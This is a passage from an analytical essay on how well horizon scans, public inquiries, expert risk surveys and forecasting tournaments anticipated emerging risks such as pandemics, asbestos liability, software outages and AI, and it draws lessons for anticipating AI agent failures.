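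The review did not look for major developments between 2009 and 2019 that the panel had missed, so nobody knows whether the scan would have prevented another surprise like biofuels. Scoring more of the series would also be useful. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (2026) is the 17th edition and again has 15 issues. Eight editions are now at least ten years old and cover about 120 topics, enough to give a much narrower range than 15% to 58%. Scoring them need not be expensive, since the whole exercise has an annual budget of £9,000, according to Sutherland and Ockendon.

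### How vague topics score well

Sutherland and Ockendon say that their most successful issues are often specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. They mean that specific issues are more useful, and they are right, but a panel that wanted a high score would have an incentive to choose less specific issues.

A forecast about a broad topic is right if any of the specific risks it covers happens. Suppose AI agents could lose their customers' money in 20 ways, each with an independent 10% chance of happening in the next five years. A panel that flags "AI agents lose customers' money" has about an 88% chance of being right (1 − 0.9²⁰), while a panel that names one of the 20 ways has a 10% chance. The broad panel looks almost nine times as accurate, although it may know less about the risks.

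Insurers' reviews of their own reports show this problem. Swiss Re's chief risk officer said of the 2015 SONAR report that many topics might never become significant risks but "some definitely will" (Insurance Journal, 2015). The statement doesn't specify which topics or by when, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it. Swiss Re's retrospective article *10 years of SONAR* groups past topics under headings such as infectious disease, climate change and digitalisation, and describes what has since happened in each area. It notes that the 2013 report named pandemics among several possible causes of supply-chain disruption, and says this now seems "prophetic".

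The warning was sensible, and companies that acted on it would have been better off in 2020. But an influenza pandemic had spread around the world in 2009, so listing another pandemic took no special foresight. The article also doesn't give the number of topics, identify those that came to nothing, or list any important risk that the reports missed. It classes solar storms as a "latent" risk because they have not yet led to large claims. If every risk that hasn't happened is classed as latent, no topic can count as a false alarm.

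Swiss Re might reply that this is the wrong test. The article defines success as losses avoided through early action, and Swiss Re's *Ten years on, SONAR's aim remains helping society prepare* (2022) gives priority to the question "Could we have been better prepared?" That is a reasonable aim, but Swiss Re would still need evidence of meeting it, such as which clients changed their policies or supply chains after reading a report and how much less they lost. A list of risks that materialised doesn't provide that evidence, and by Swiss Re's own definition each risk on it may be a case where early action failed.

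Consultancies have a similar interest in a favourable verdict. In *Looking back from the horizon*, the foresight firm Firetail reviews two of its own reports, one from 2014 on British international development charities and one from 2015 on the chemical sciences. Firetail says it got some signals right and underestimated others, and that one or two faded. For each of six signals in the chemistry report, it compares the path the report implied with what happened.

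The firm deserves credit for looking back at all, and for admitting that foresight is otherwise "a trade with no feedback". It also usefully distinguishes between kinds of error, since a forecaster can be right about a trend but wrong about its pace, scale, cause or the people it affects. But the article is better evidence of how such a firm thinks about its mistakes than of how often it makes them. The staff judged their own work, and had to reconstruct the predicted paths because the original reports had flagged signals without making explicit forecasts. The article also ends with an invitation to buy the firm's scanning services.

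Horizon scanners often assess their own work, even when they have nothing to sell. The futurist Andy Hines describes a project in which his team and the US Forest Service followed six emerging issues for five years, then drew a diagram of how far they thought each one had moved. The work is valuable as monitoring, and Hines concludes from such exercises that change is usually slower than people think. But as a score, it depends on the views of people who already knew the issues well.

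Scanners could avoid most of these problems by stating, when they publish a list, what would count as each item coming true and by what date. Outsiders could then judge the outcomes, ideally without knowing which items on a mixed list had been flagged and which had not. The Birmingham and invasive-species studies come closest to this because they had definite candidates to check.

### Known candidates and new AI failures

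The best-scoring scanners were looking for new drugs, which made their task much easier. A drug usually spends years in clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it, and the companies running those trials register them publicly. The scanners mainly had to judge which of the drugs in registered trials would matter.

Invasive species are nearly as visible. Of the 31 listed species that arrived in Britain, 19 had been found there before 2013 but had not established themselves, and 30 had already been recorded in Britain, western Europe or the Baltic. Peyton and colleagues estimate that a listed species had a 52% chance of arriving if it had an earlier British record and a 23% chance if it did not. They also cite a finding that a quarter of invasive species worldwide have no earlier history of invasion. The 2025 British scan would have excluded any such species, because Roy and colleagues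 only considered species with documented histories of invasion and harm in similar climates.

A failure mode that has appeared in one AI system is much like a species that has reached France. The same failure could appear at other companies whose agents use the same or a similar model. A panel could list the failures that testers have seen and rank them by how likely each is to appear in banks, hospitals or shops within a year. The record of the top ten species suggests that experts can do this well, at least when they have good information about where a problem has occurred and how it might spread.

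Nobody has a comparable list of failures that have never occurred. A panel could create one by imagining, say, 1,000 ways agents might go wrong. If only one of them later happened, and the panel was as accurate as the Birmingham centre, it would flag about 270 of the ideas and have a 71% chance of including the real failure. Engineers might still find those 270 ideas worth testing. But the panel could not flag a failure missing from its list, however good its judgement was, and its measured sensitivity would not reflect that failure unless somebody later counted it as a miss.

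Scanners can also spot a candidate but misjudge its impact. techUK's article on British government scanning, *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise*, gives the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as an example of such a surprise. OpenAI had offered developers access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020, so the basic technology was no secret. Governments were surprised largely by how quickly the public adopted it and how much that changed.

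People who scan for AI risks could check their predictions sooner than ecologists, who waited ten years to score theirs. Because models change so quickly, a panel that lists possible agent failures in December 2026 could score many of them by the end of 2027 and change its methods before the next list. To count its misses, the panel would also need reports of failures it had not predicted, including those that developers found and fixed before anyone outside the company noticed.

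## Inquiries and case histories of risks missed or ignored

Scoring a scan for emerging risks rarely shows which risks the scanners missed. A public inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards, often with access to internal papers and the officials who wrote them. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of why warnings fail, but because they start from disasters, they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

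A warning system can fail in three ways. It can miss a risk, it can list the risk in the wrong form, so that people prepare for something too different from what happens, or it can describe the risk well enough but nobody acts. A wider search would help with the first failure, better scenarios with the second, and more money or authority with the third. British pandemic planning before Covid-19 failed in all three ways.

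### British pandemic planning before Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found that official assessments had treated pandemic influenza as the UK's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19, although some expert surveys ranked pandemics much lower. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he received a briefing note that gave the chance of an influenza pandemic as 3% a year and the death toll in a reasonable worst case as 750,000. Officials derived the 3% from the three pandemics of the twentieth century. An annual chance of 3% implies a chance of about 14% over five years.

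The classified assessments had two scenarios for human infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other emerging disease.

| Year of assessment | Deaths, influenza pandemic | Deaths, other emerging disease | Other casualties, other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

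The 2017 public register put deaths from an emerging disease even lower, at up to 100. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 deaths in the UK had involved Covid-19, which is over 1,000 times the 2019 figure for an emerging disease but less than a third of the figure for influenza. A scorer would count a correct alarm if any pandemic qualified, but a miss if it had to be a coronavirus pandemic.

Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2002–03. In 2013 an expert committee had advised the health department that another outbreak like it was likely, but that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" was possible beyond this. The committee did not rule out a much larger outbreak, but the department's scenario did not include one. Officials could make the same omission with an AI failure that experts consider possible but can't quantify,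 if they list only the mild version that has already occurred.

Officials assumed that the influenza scenario would represent all pandemics well enough. That scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus, and planners came to treat mass illness and death as unavoidable. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak, but that outbreak had only about 2,000 cases. As a result, neither scenario required a system that could test and trace millions of people, and Britain had to build one during the pandemic. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it planned only for small agent failures that staff could correct one by one and for a catastrophe that nobody could stop.

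The assessments also left out harm caused by the response. In April 2022 a government board called this a significant gap, noting that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020. A plan to switch off a widely used AI model would have an equivalent gap if it did not cover which hospitals and banks would stop working.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. In her view, the system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly. Influenza planning did help in 2020, when ministers based much of their emergency legislation on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. The Inquiry also accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. But adding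 one scenario, for a new respiratory disease that spreads as widely as influenza, would have filled much of the gap without requiring planners to prepare for everything.

Some of the failures had little to do with scenarios. Between 2008 and 2019, risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed. It obtained only an interim plan that a health agency had written for its own response to SARS in 2003, and another agency's 2014 internal plan for MERS, a related disease. An AI developer's safety report could be falsely reassuring in the same way if it cited a shutdown procedure that nobody has tried.

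In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its 2018–19 risk register that inadequate planning might leave health and social care unable to cope with an emergency. The department did too little about this because, the Inquiry heard, it lacked the resources. In Wales, the government had become better able to limit the effects of a pandemic, according to its risk scores. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh government's most senior official, later admitted that the assessments were too general and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

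Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the national assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but inconsistently for preventing them. He raised this with officials twice more in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". The people responsible already had the warning, so a better scan for risks would not have helped.

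A worst-case scenario can delay action. Mark Sedwill, head of the civil service when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act partly because it focused on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Planners need to know the probability of a pandemic to decide years ahead how much to spend, but once the disease is spreading, waiting for a better estimate leaves less time to respond.

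### What the government changed

The government's 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. According to a progress report from the UK Government (2025), the Cabinet Office and the responsible department now jointly lead planning for "whole-system" emergencies, such as pandemics and national power cuts. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, which sets out when it would take over the response.

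By mid-2025, five groups of outside experts were reviewing the risk assessments, and officials expected to add three more by early 2026. The government also planned to try red teams, which look for weaknesses in a plan. It scheduled a national pandemic exercise for autumn 2025 and proposed another large exercise each year from 2026 to 2030, covering various emergencies.

The UK government has been slowest to address the Inquiry's main criticism, that it relied on a single scenario for each risk. In September 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using a range of scenarios, but the government's review of how to give additional scenarios more prominence was not due to begin until late 2025. The government's guide to the 2026 register still describes only one version of disease X, though the classified assessment may include others.

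The government and the academy were also developing a pilot to assess how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. This may be the most useful change for unfamiliar risks. Officials can find out how many people they could test for a new disease, or how quickly they could disconnect an AI agent from hospital computers, without first estimating how likely either emergency is.

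### Entries added after events

On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many doctors in England lost access to patient records. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many of the machines by hand. The government says the 2026 register's new entry for "digital resilience failure" builds on lessons from this outage.

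A similar event had appeared in insurance research in 2014, three years before Swiss Re's experts raised the danger of shared cloud providers. *Sybil Logic Bomb*, a scenario from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, described harmful code reaching companies through a routine upgrade to widely used database software. The scenario involved deliberate sabotage, whereas CrowdStrike's fault was an accident. The closest precedent was a real event in April 2010, when an update from the antivirus company McAfee caused its software to flag part of Windows as a virus, disabling computers in hospitals, police forces and businesses.

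The British government had listed part of this risk in its 2023 register, which included, for example, a technical failure at a large bank. The main problem was the register's format. It divided failures by sector, so it poorly described a fault in software that banks, airlines and doctors all use, which affects several departments at once. A faulty update to a frontier model could likewise disrupt businesses in many sectors at the same time.

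The new entry also took two years to appear, because officials did not include it in the January 2025 edition. It gave no advance warning of the outage itself but may still give planners useful notice of the next one.

The attacks that prompted the register's new entry for water infrastructure had precedents too. In 2000 a former contractor in Queensland, Australia, used radio equipment to take control of sewage pumps and released about 800,000 litres of sewage. Swiss Re mentioned water systems in its 2013 warning about cyber attacks. In November 2023 attackers whom the American government linked to Iran took over equipment at a water company in Pennsylvania.

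British officials may still have considered this risk. Earlier registers had entries for cyber attacks on other infrastructure, such as gas and electricity, and for a loss of drinking water, and officials may reasonably have thought that these entries covered the consequences.

Events abroad can give a country some warning before it has a disaster of its own. In 2025 a voltage surge caused large power cuts in Spain and Portugal, and the British government used what it learned to update the entry for a national power outage in its risk register.

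### Asbestos and the insurers who forgot

*Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001), part of the European Environment Agency's two-volume collection of case histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*, dates the first warning to 1898. That year Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient said that all nine others working in the room when he started had since died.

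Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but said that employers were now trying to control the dust. Nobody checked the story about the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. In 1930 a proper survey of 363 workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and in two-thirds of those employed for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust regulations the next year, but prosecuted only two offenders between 1931 and 1968.

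By 1918, long before the survey, life insurers in the United States and Canada were generally refusing to cover asbestos workers. Gee and Greenberg write that the industry later forgot this precaution. That is true of the industry as a whole, but the later losses fell mainly on liability insurers. Life insurers in 1918 needed to know only that the workers died young, while liability insurers would also have had to foresee that sick workers could successfully sue the companies that made the products. American courts began to adopt the legal rule that made such suits much easier to win only in the 1960s.

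*Measurement of Asbestos Bodily Injury Liabilities* (Cross and Doucette, 1997) describes how asbestos claims developed. Workers had claimed on their employers' insurance since the 1950s. The first significant lawsuit against manufacturers, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, began in 1970, and the worker's side won in 1973. The court held that a manufacturer was liable if it knew of the danger and failed to warn people adequately. A manufacturer could also have to pay for the whole injury unless it could show which part of the harm it had caused.

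A second set of court decisions, from 1980 onwards, greatly increased the insurers' losses. Asbestos can take 40 years or more to cause disease, so judges had to decide which year's policy should pay. Suppose a worker first breathed in fibres in 1950 and fell ill in 1980, and the manufacturer had a separate policy for each of those 31 years, each with a $1 million limit. If the injury happened when doctors could first diagnose it, only the 1980 policy would apply. Most courts instead decided that the injury had continued throughout the period, or at least for as long as the worker was exposed. If it had continued throughout, the manufacturer could draw on all 31 policies, for up to $31 million, to cover claims like this one.

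Insurers mostly began excluding asbestos from their policies in the late 1970s and early 1980s, roughly 60 years after life insurers started turning away asbestos workers. They started with the main manufacturers, then moved on to smaller ones and distributors. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, and lawyers then looked for other companies to sue. In the mid-1980s, insurers and manufacturers signed the Wellington Agreement, which settled some of their disputes over how much the old policies should pay.

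*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) found that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002, and that defendants and insurers had paid $70 billion. Estimates of future claims were repeatedly too low. In 1996, Lloyd's set up a company called Equitas to handle its old liabilities, largely for asbestos and pollution. In 2000, Insurance Journal reported that Equitas had added £711 million to its reserves and that analysts thought this might not be enough. AM Best's December 2025 *Best's Special Report* puts the insurance industry's eventual net asbestos losses at $100 billion.

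Gee and Greenberg also describe a problem they call the "latency lacuna". Whenever factories improved their dust control, owners could argue that earlier deaths were no longer evidence about current conditions. Nobody could test this for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to develop, and by then the factories had changed again. AI failures usually appear much faster than cancer, but a developer that replaces its models every few months can similarly argue that research on an old model doesn't apply to the new one.

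### Late lessons and false alarms

The 2001 volume of *Late lessons* has 14 case studies, and the 2013 second volume adds others, including leaded petrol, mercury, second-hand smoke and the effects of insecticides on honeybees. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats the first volume's conclusion that a lack of political will to reduce hazards seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

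If so, most of the cases are ones in which people received warnings and did not act on them. But the editors chose only cases in which early warnings existed, so the collection can't show whether ignored warnings are more common than complete surprises.

The first volume also included no false alarms, meaning cases where precautions had proved unnecessary. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest some, but received no suitable examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases by collecting 88 examples of what critics had called over-regulation and comparing each with the scientific evidence.

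About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was unsettled. In other cases regulators had never acted, or critics had looked at only one of several possible harms. Only four cases met Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm: a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for expected losses from a crop disease that did not return.

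Hansen and Tickner's work is a useful check on people who cite lists of supposed scares, but four in 88 is not the rate at which early warnings prove false. They count a false alarm only if regulators acted on it and scientists later had high confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They exclude a claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer because nobody regulated coffee, but a horizon scanner would count it as a false alarm. The Birmingham scanners, who did count such cases, had 31 false alarms among 36 flags.

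Later evidence may also change how the unsettled cases are classified. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as unsettled in 2013, partly because there were few long-term studies. In 2024 a large review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

The swine flu case shows how a reasonable warning can turn out to be wrong. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. As far as scientists knew, every new strain of influenza had caused a major epidemic. In 1957, Americans had received only about a quarter of the available vaccine before mass outbreaks began. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at an initial cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Health officials linked the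 vaccine to roughly one extra case of a rare nerve disorder for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Some of these patients died.

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Supporters of immediate vaccination thought that distribution would then take too long. The delay was a real risk, but storage would have kept most of the benefit of preparing and avoided most of the harm. An AI developer that receives an uncertain warning may be able to do something similar, such as build and test a restriction on its agents before deciding whether to impose it.

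### Weak links between scans and decisions

Public-sector horizon scanners often have trouble getting anyone to use their work. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence framework* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) summarises reviews of scanning in British government agencies and a network of Australasian ones. The reviews found that scans fitted poorly with the timing and priorities of decisions, that officials struggled to engage with uncertainty, and that nobody meaningfully evaluated the results or showed how to use them.

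Part of the problem is that early signs don't look like the evidence officials usually rely on. They may come from a blog, a company website or one expert's opinion. A minister who has to defend a decision in Parliament will understandably want stronger evidence.

Garnett and colleagues tried to make such material more credible in a three-year programme for a group of British departments and agencies. They searched more than 600 online sources, checked whether each claim was plausible, and asked experts to score its likelihood and impact over several rounds. More than 250 people from 20 organisations took part. When the experts couldn't agree on an issue, the team returned it to the database for later scans.

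This probably made the results easier to defend, but it could also delay the most unfamiliar warnings, which are the hardest to agree on. Involving more experts did not make the findings more certain, and complaints about biased or unrepresentative panels sometimes discredited them. The uses that Garnett and colleagues describe include a study of Britain's food supply to 2035 and another of water management to 2050. Both may have been valuable, but they were further studies rather than decisions.

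The alert system for the yellow-legged hornet led much more directly to action, because a team had to respond to each sighting. A list of possible AI agent failures is more likely to be ignored if the managers who decide when to release a model don't have to respond to it.

### Selection and hindsight

Case histories may make officials look worse at handling warnings than they are. Suppose officials receive 500 warnings in ten years and act on 50 of them. Ten of the 500 are correct, and officials act on five of those in time to prevent a disaster. The other five disasters happen, and the inquiry into each will find an ignored warning. Yet 10% of the warnings that officials acted on were correct, compared with about 1% of those they ignored, so they were choosing fairly well. No inquiry will examine the 445 ignored warnings that came to nothing, and few will examine the five disasters that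 officials prevented.

Knowing the outcome also makes an old warning seem clearer than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who were told that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at about 57%, compared with about 34% among those who weren't told the result.

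The editors of *Late lessons* were aware of the danger and asked authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Fischhoff found that people largely fail to ignore an outcome even when asked to.

Documents written before the event are a better safeguard against hindsight, and the Covid-19 Inquiry had several. In 2010 a review of the response to swine flu, a milder pandemic that began in 2009, warned that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Walport wrote his letter about prevention in 2013. In July 2019, about six months before Covid-19 reached Britain, his successor Patrick Vallance wrote to Hammond that the national assessment did not adequately capture how risks amplify one another.

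But all three criticised the method, and none predicted a coronavirus pandemic. The Inquiry's case that one was foreseeable depends more on SARS and MERS, which showed that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people. Before 2020, an official could also have taken those outbreaks as evidence that health services could contain such viruses, since they had largely done so both times. The evidence that Britain's method was flawed is therefore stronger than the evidence that officials should have expected a coronavirus pandemic.

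## Expert rankings and forecasts compared with events

Annual surveys of expert opinion partly avoid hindsight bias, because each edition is a dated record of what experts feared at the time. The longest-running surveys began before Covid-19 and the arrival of ChatGPT, so their earlier editions can be compared with both events.

### Who answers the surveys

The insurer Allianz publishes its Risk Barometer every January. According to Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026), the latest edition surveyed 3,338 managers, brokers and insurance specialists in 97 countries and territories. Each respondent names up to three risks they consider most important in an industry they know, and Allianz ranks the risks by the share of respondents who name them.

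AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) ranks 25 risks using the votes of 3,595 people in 57 countries whom it calls experts. Each picks five risks by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. AXA awards five points for a first choice, four for a second, and so on down to one. 82% of these experts worked for AXA, mostly in risk management, and they did not need expertise in any particular risk. AXA also polled 23,000 members of the public.

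Two North American actuarial bodies run an Emerging Risk Survey, now in its 19th year. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) describes the January 2026 round, which had more than 350 respondents from insurance and financial services. From a list of 17 risks, respondents chose the one likely to have the greatest impact on their own organisation that year and the one likely to have the greatest impact three or more years ahead.

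The World Economic Forum surveys more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and charities for its annual *Global Risks Report*. They rate how severe each of 33 global risks would be over the next two years and the next ten.

None of the four surveys currently asks for a probability.

### Pandemics before and after 2020

| Survey | Last rank before Covid-19 | First rank after it began | Later rank |
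|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | 17th (January 2020) | 2nd (January 2021) | 13th (January 2023) |
| AXA's experts | 8th (2019) | 1st (2020) | Outside the top ten (2025) |
| World Economic Forum | 10th for impact (January 2020) | 1st for impact (January 2021) | Outside the two-year top ten (January 2026) |

In all three surveys, pandemics rose to first or second place in the first edition after Covid-19 began. More than 2,700 risk experts took part in AXA's 2020 survey, according to PropertyCasualty360. A sample that large keeps random error small, but it doesn't reduce the error that arises when most respondents have the same blind spot or have read the same news.

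The surveys included pandemics, and ranking them tenth out of 30 risks for impact was a reasonable warning about the category. But while Allianz's respondents ranked pandemics 17th, British officials treated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. The officials had to consider deaths across the whole population, whereas risk managers were thinking about what might soon hurt a company.

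The rankings of pandemic risk also changed far more than the risk itself. British officials had based their estimate of 3% a year on a count of past pandemics, and adding one more to a record of over a century raises such an estimate by less than one percentage point. In Allianz's ranking, however, pandemic risk rose 15 places in one year and fell 11 over the next two.

### AI's rise

| Edition | Allianz | AXA's experts | Actuaries | World Economic Forum, two years | World Economic Forum, ten years |
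|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12th | 14th | Outside top five | – | – |
| 2023 | 14th | 4th | 3rd | – | – |
| 2024 | 12th | 4th | 1st | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 10th | 4th | 3rd | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 30th | 5th |

The columns are only roughly comparable. AXA's category is "AI and big data". The actuaries voted on "disruptive technology" until 2025 and on "artificial intelligence adverse outcomes" in 2026. The World Economic Forum had no separate AI category before its 2024 edition. Allianz's earlier editions had a category called "new technologies", with AI as one example, so some of the jump from 10th to 2nd may come from the new name.

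AI first rose sharply in the rankings after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Allianz (2026) gives AI's rank as 11th in 2021. AI had fallen to 14th by January 2023, in a survey that Allianz's respondents answered at about the time of the release. AXA's experts moved AI up ten places in their next survey, and the actuaries ranked disruptive technology first by the middle of 2023. Like the governments that ChatGPT surprised, most of these respondents probably reacted to a popular product and not to the technology behind it.

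AI's rise in the 2026 rankings may have come before the events that would justify it. Allianz's respondents answered in late 2025. AXA published its new ranking on 13 October 2026, and AI replaced climate change at the top, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat*. AXA's 2025 survey had run from mid-May to mid-June. If the company kept to the same months in 2026, its experts put AI first shortly before the agent incidents of that summer. *AI tops AXA’s risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that only 9% of the experts who named AI thought the authorities were well prepared.

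That would be a correct warning about a category, with a lead time of a few months. It was much weaker as a warning about agents. Allianz's examples of AI risk are implementation problems, legal liability and misinformation. AXA's list has a separate entry for "risks related to smart and autonomous systems", which is a closer match to an agent that exceeds its instructions, but that entry did not make the experts' top ten in 2025. Among the small group of experts who did choose it, 43% said it was emerging rapidly, seven points more than the year before, a rise that the headline ranking did not show.

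The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th among risks over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. These rankings may still prove right, because respondents were rating global severity, and an incident can reveal a new failure mode without doing much damage.

### Why a rank measures attention

A risk's rank can change without the risk becoming more or less likely. AXA's scoring gives points only to risks that experts place in their top five. If every expert considered pandemics the sixth most serious risk, pandemics would score zero and finish last. If a war then ended and every expert dropped war from their top five, pandemics could move into the overall top five.

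Recent news affects survey answers. At the start of 2025, 12% of respondents to the actuaries' survey named financial volatility as the greatest current risk. By the middle of the year, after the United States had announced sweeping tariffs, the share had risen to 36%, and by January 2026 it had fallen to 25%. AXA explained in a footnote to its 2025 results that most respondents had answered before the June war between Iran and Israel, so the war had little effect on the ranking.

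The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes trade wars, as the top risk over the next two years, up eight places from the year before. The Forum points out that its 2025 report warned about trade and tariffs. That warning was in a chapter of the text, while that year's survey respondents ranked the risk ninth, so the ranking alone gave a weaker warning than the chapter.

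The results also depend on who answers. Bean and Hall report separate results for just over 100 senior people. Among those at consulting firms, 35% named AI as the greatest risk for 2026. Among those at life insurers, 63% named financial volatility and 6% named AI. These percentages fit groups of about 17 and 16 people, so the 6% is probably one person. If the organisers had invited more consultants, AI might have ranked first for 2026 as well as for later years.

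Finally, a risk can fall in the rankings because people understand it better. Bean and Hall suggest this is one reason for the decline of climate change, which actuaries now include in their ordinary models. This is reasonable for a survey of emerging risks, but it means a low rank can indicate either that a danger is under control or that nobody has thought about it. Respondents who rank a technology as a high risk don't necessarily want to avoid it. In the Allianz survey that put AI second, 44% of those who answered a further question said AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and 19% said the opposite.

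An insurer can still learn from these surveys what its clients worry about and what cover they may want to buy. Researchers need forecasts with numbers and dates to test whether experts can judge how likely something is.

### A tournament with 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

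By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four results in AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
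| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The four results were not independent, because a single trend that was faster than expected could produce them all. The evidence is therefore closer to that from one surprise, which would favour the experts' view of AI by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

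The experts' optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology, which advanced more slowly than both groups expected. The experts had forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

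Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Finley's tornado forecasts raised the same problem. Someone who always predicts that AI will show no new kind of failure will score very well until a year when one occurs.

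Accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks. On this evidence, a government can't settle an argument about whether AI might cause a catastrophe by asking whichever side better predicted test scores. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

### The newer panel on AI

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer new questions roughly every month for three years. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The topics include test scores, hiring by technology companies and the overall effect of AI on society.

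*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year. In September 2026, less than a year after the panel's launch, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the others, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

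Other people's forecasts on this question were worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate of when a result of this kind would occur was about 2054. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the institute's panel, had given such a result a 7% chance of occurring by the end of 2027.

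Todd also compares several of the panel's other forecasts with results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
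| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most of the panel) | Reached in April 2026 |
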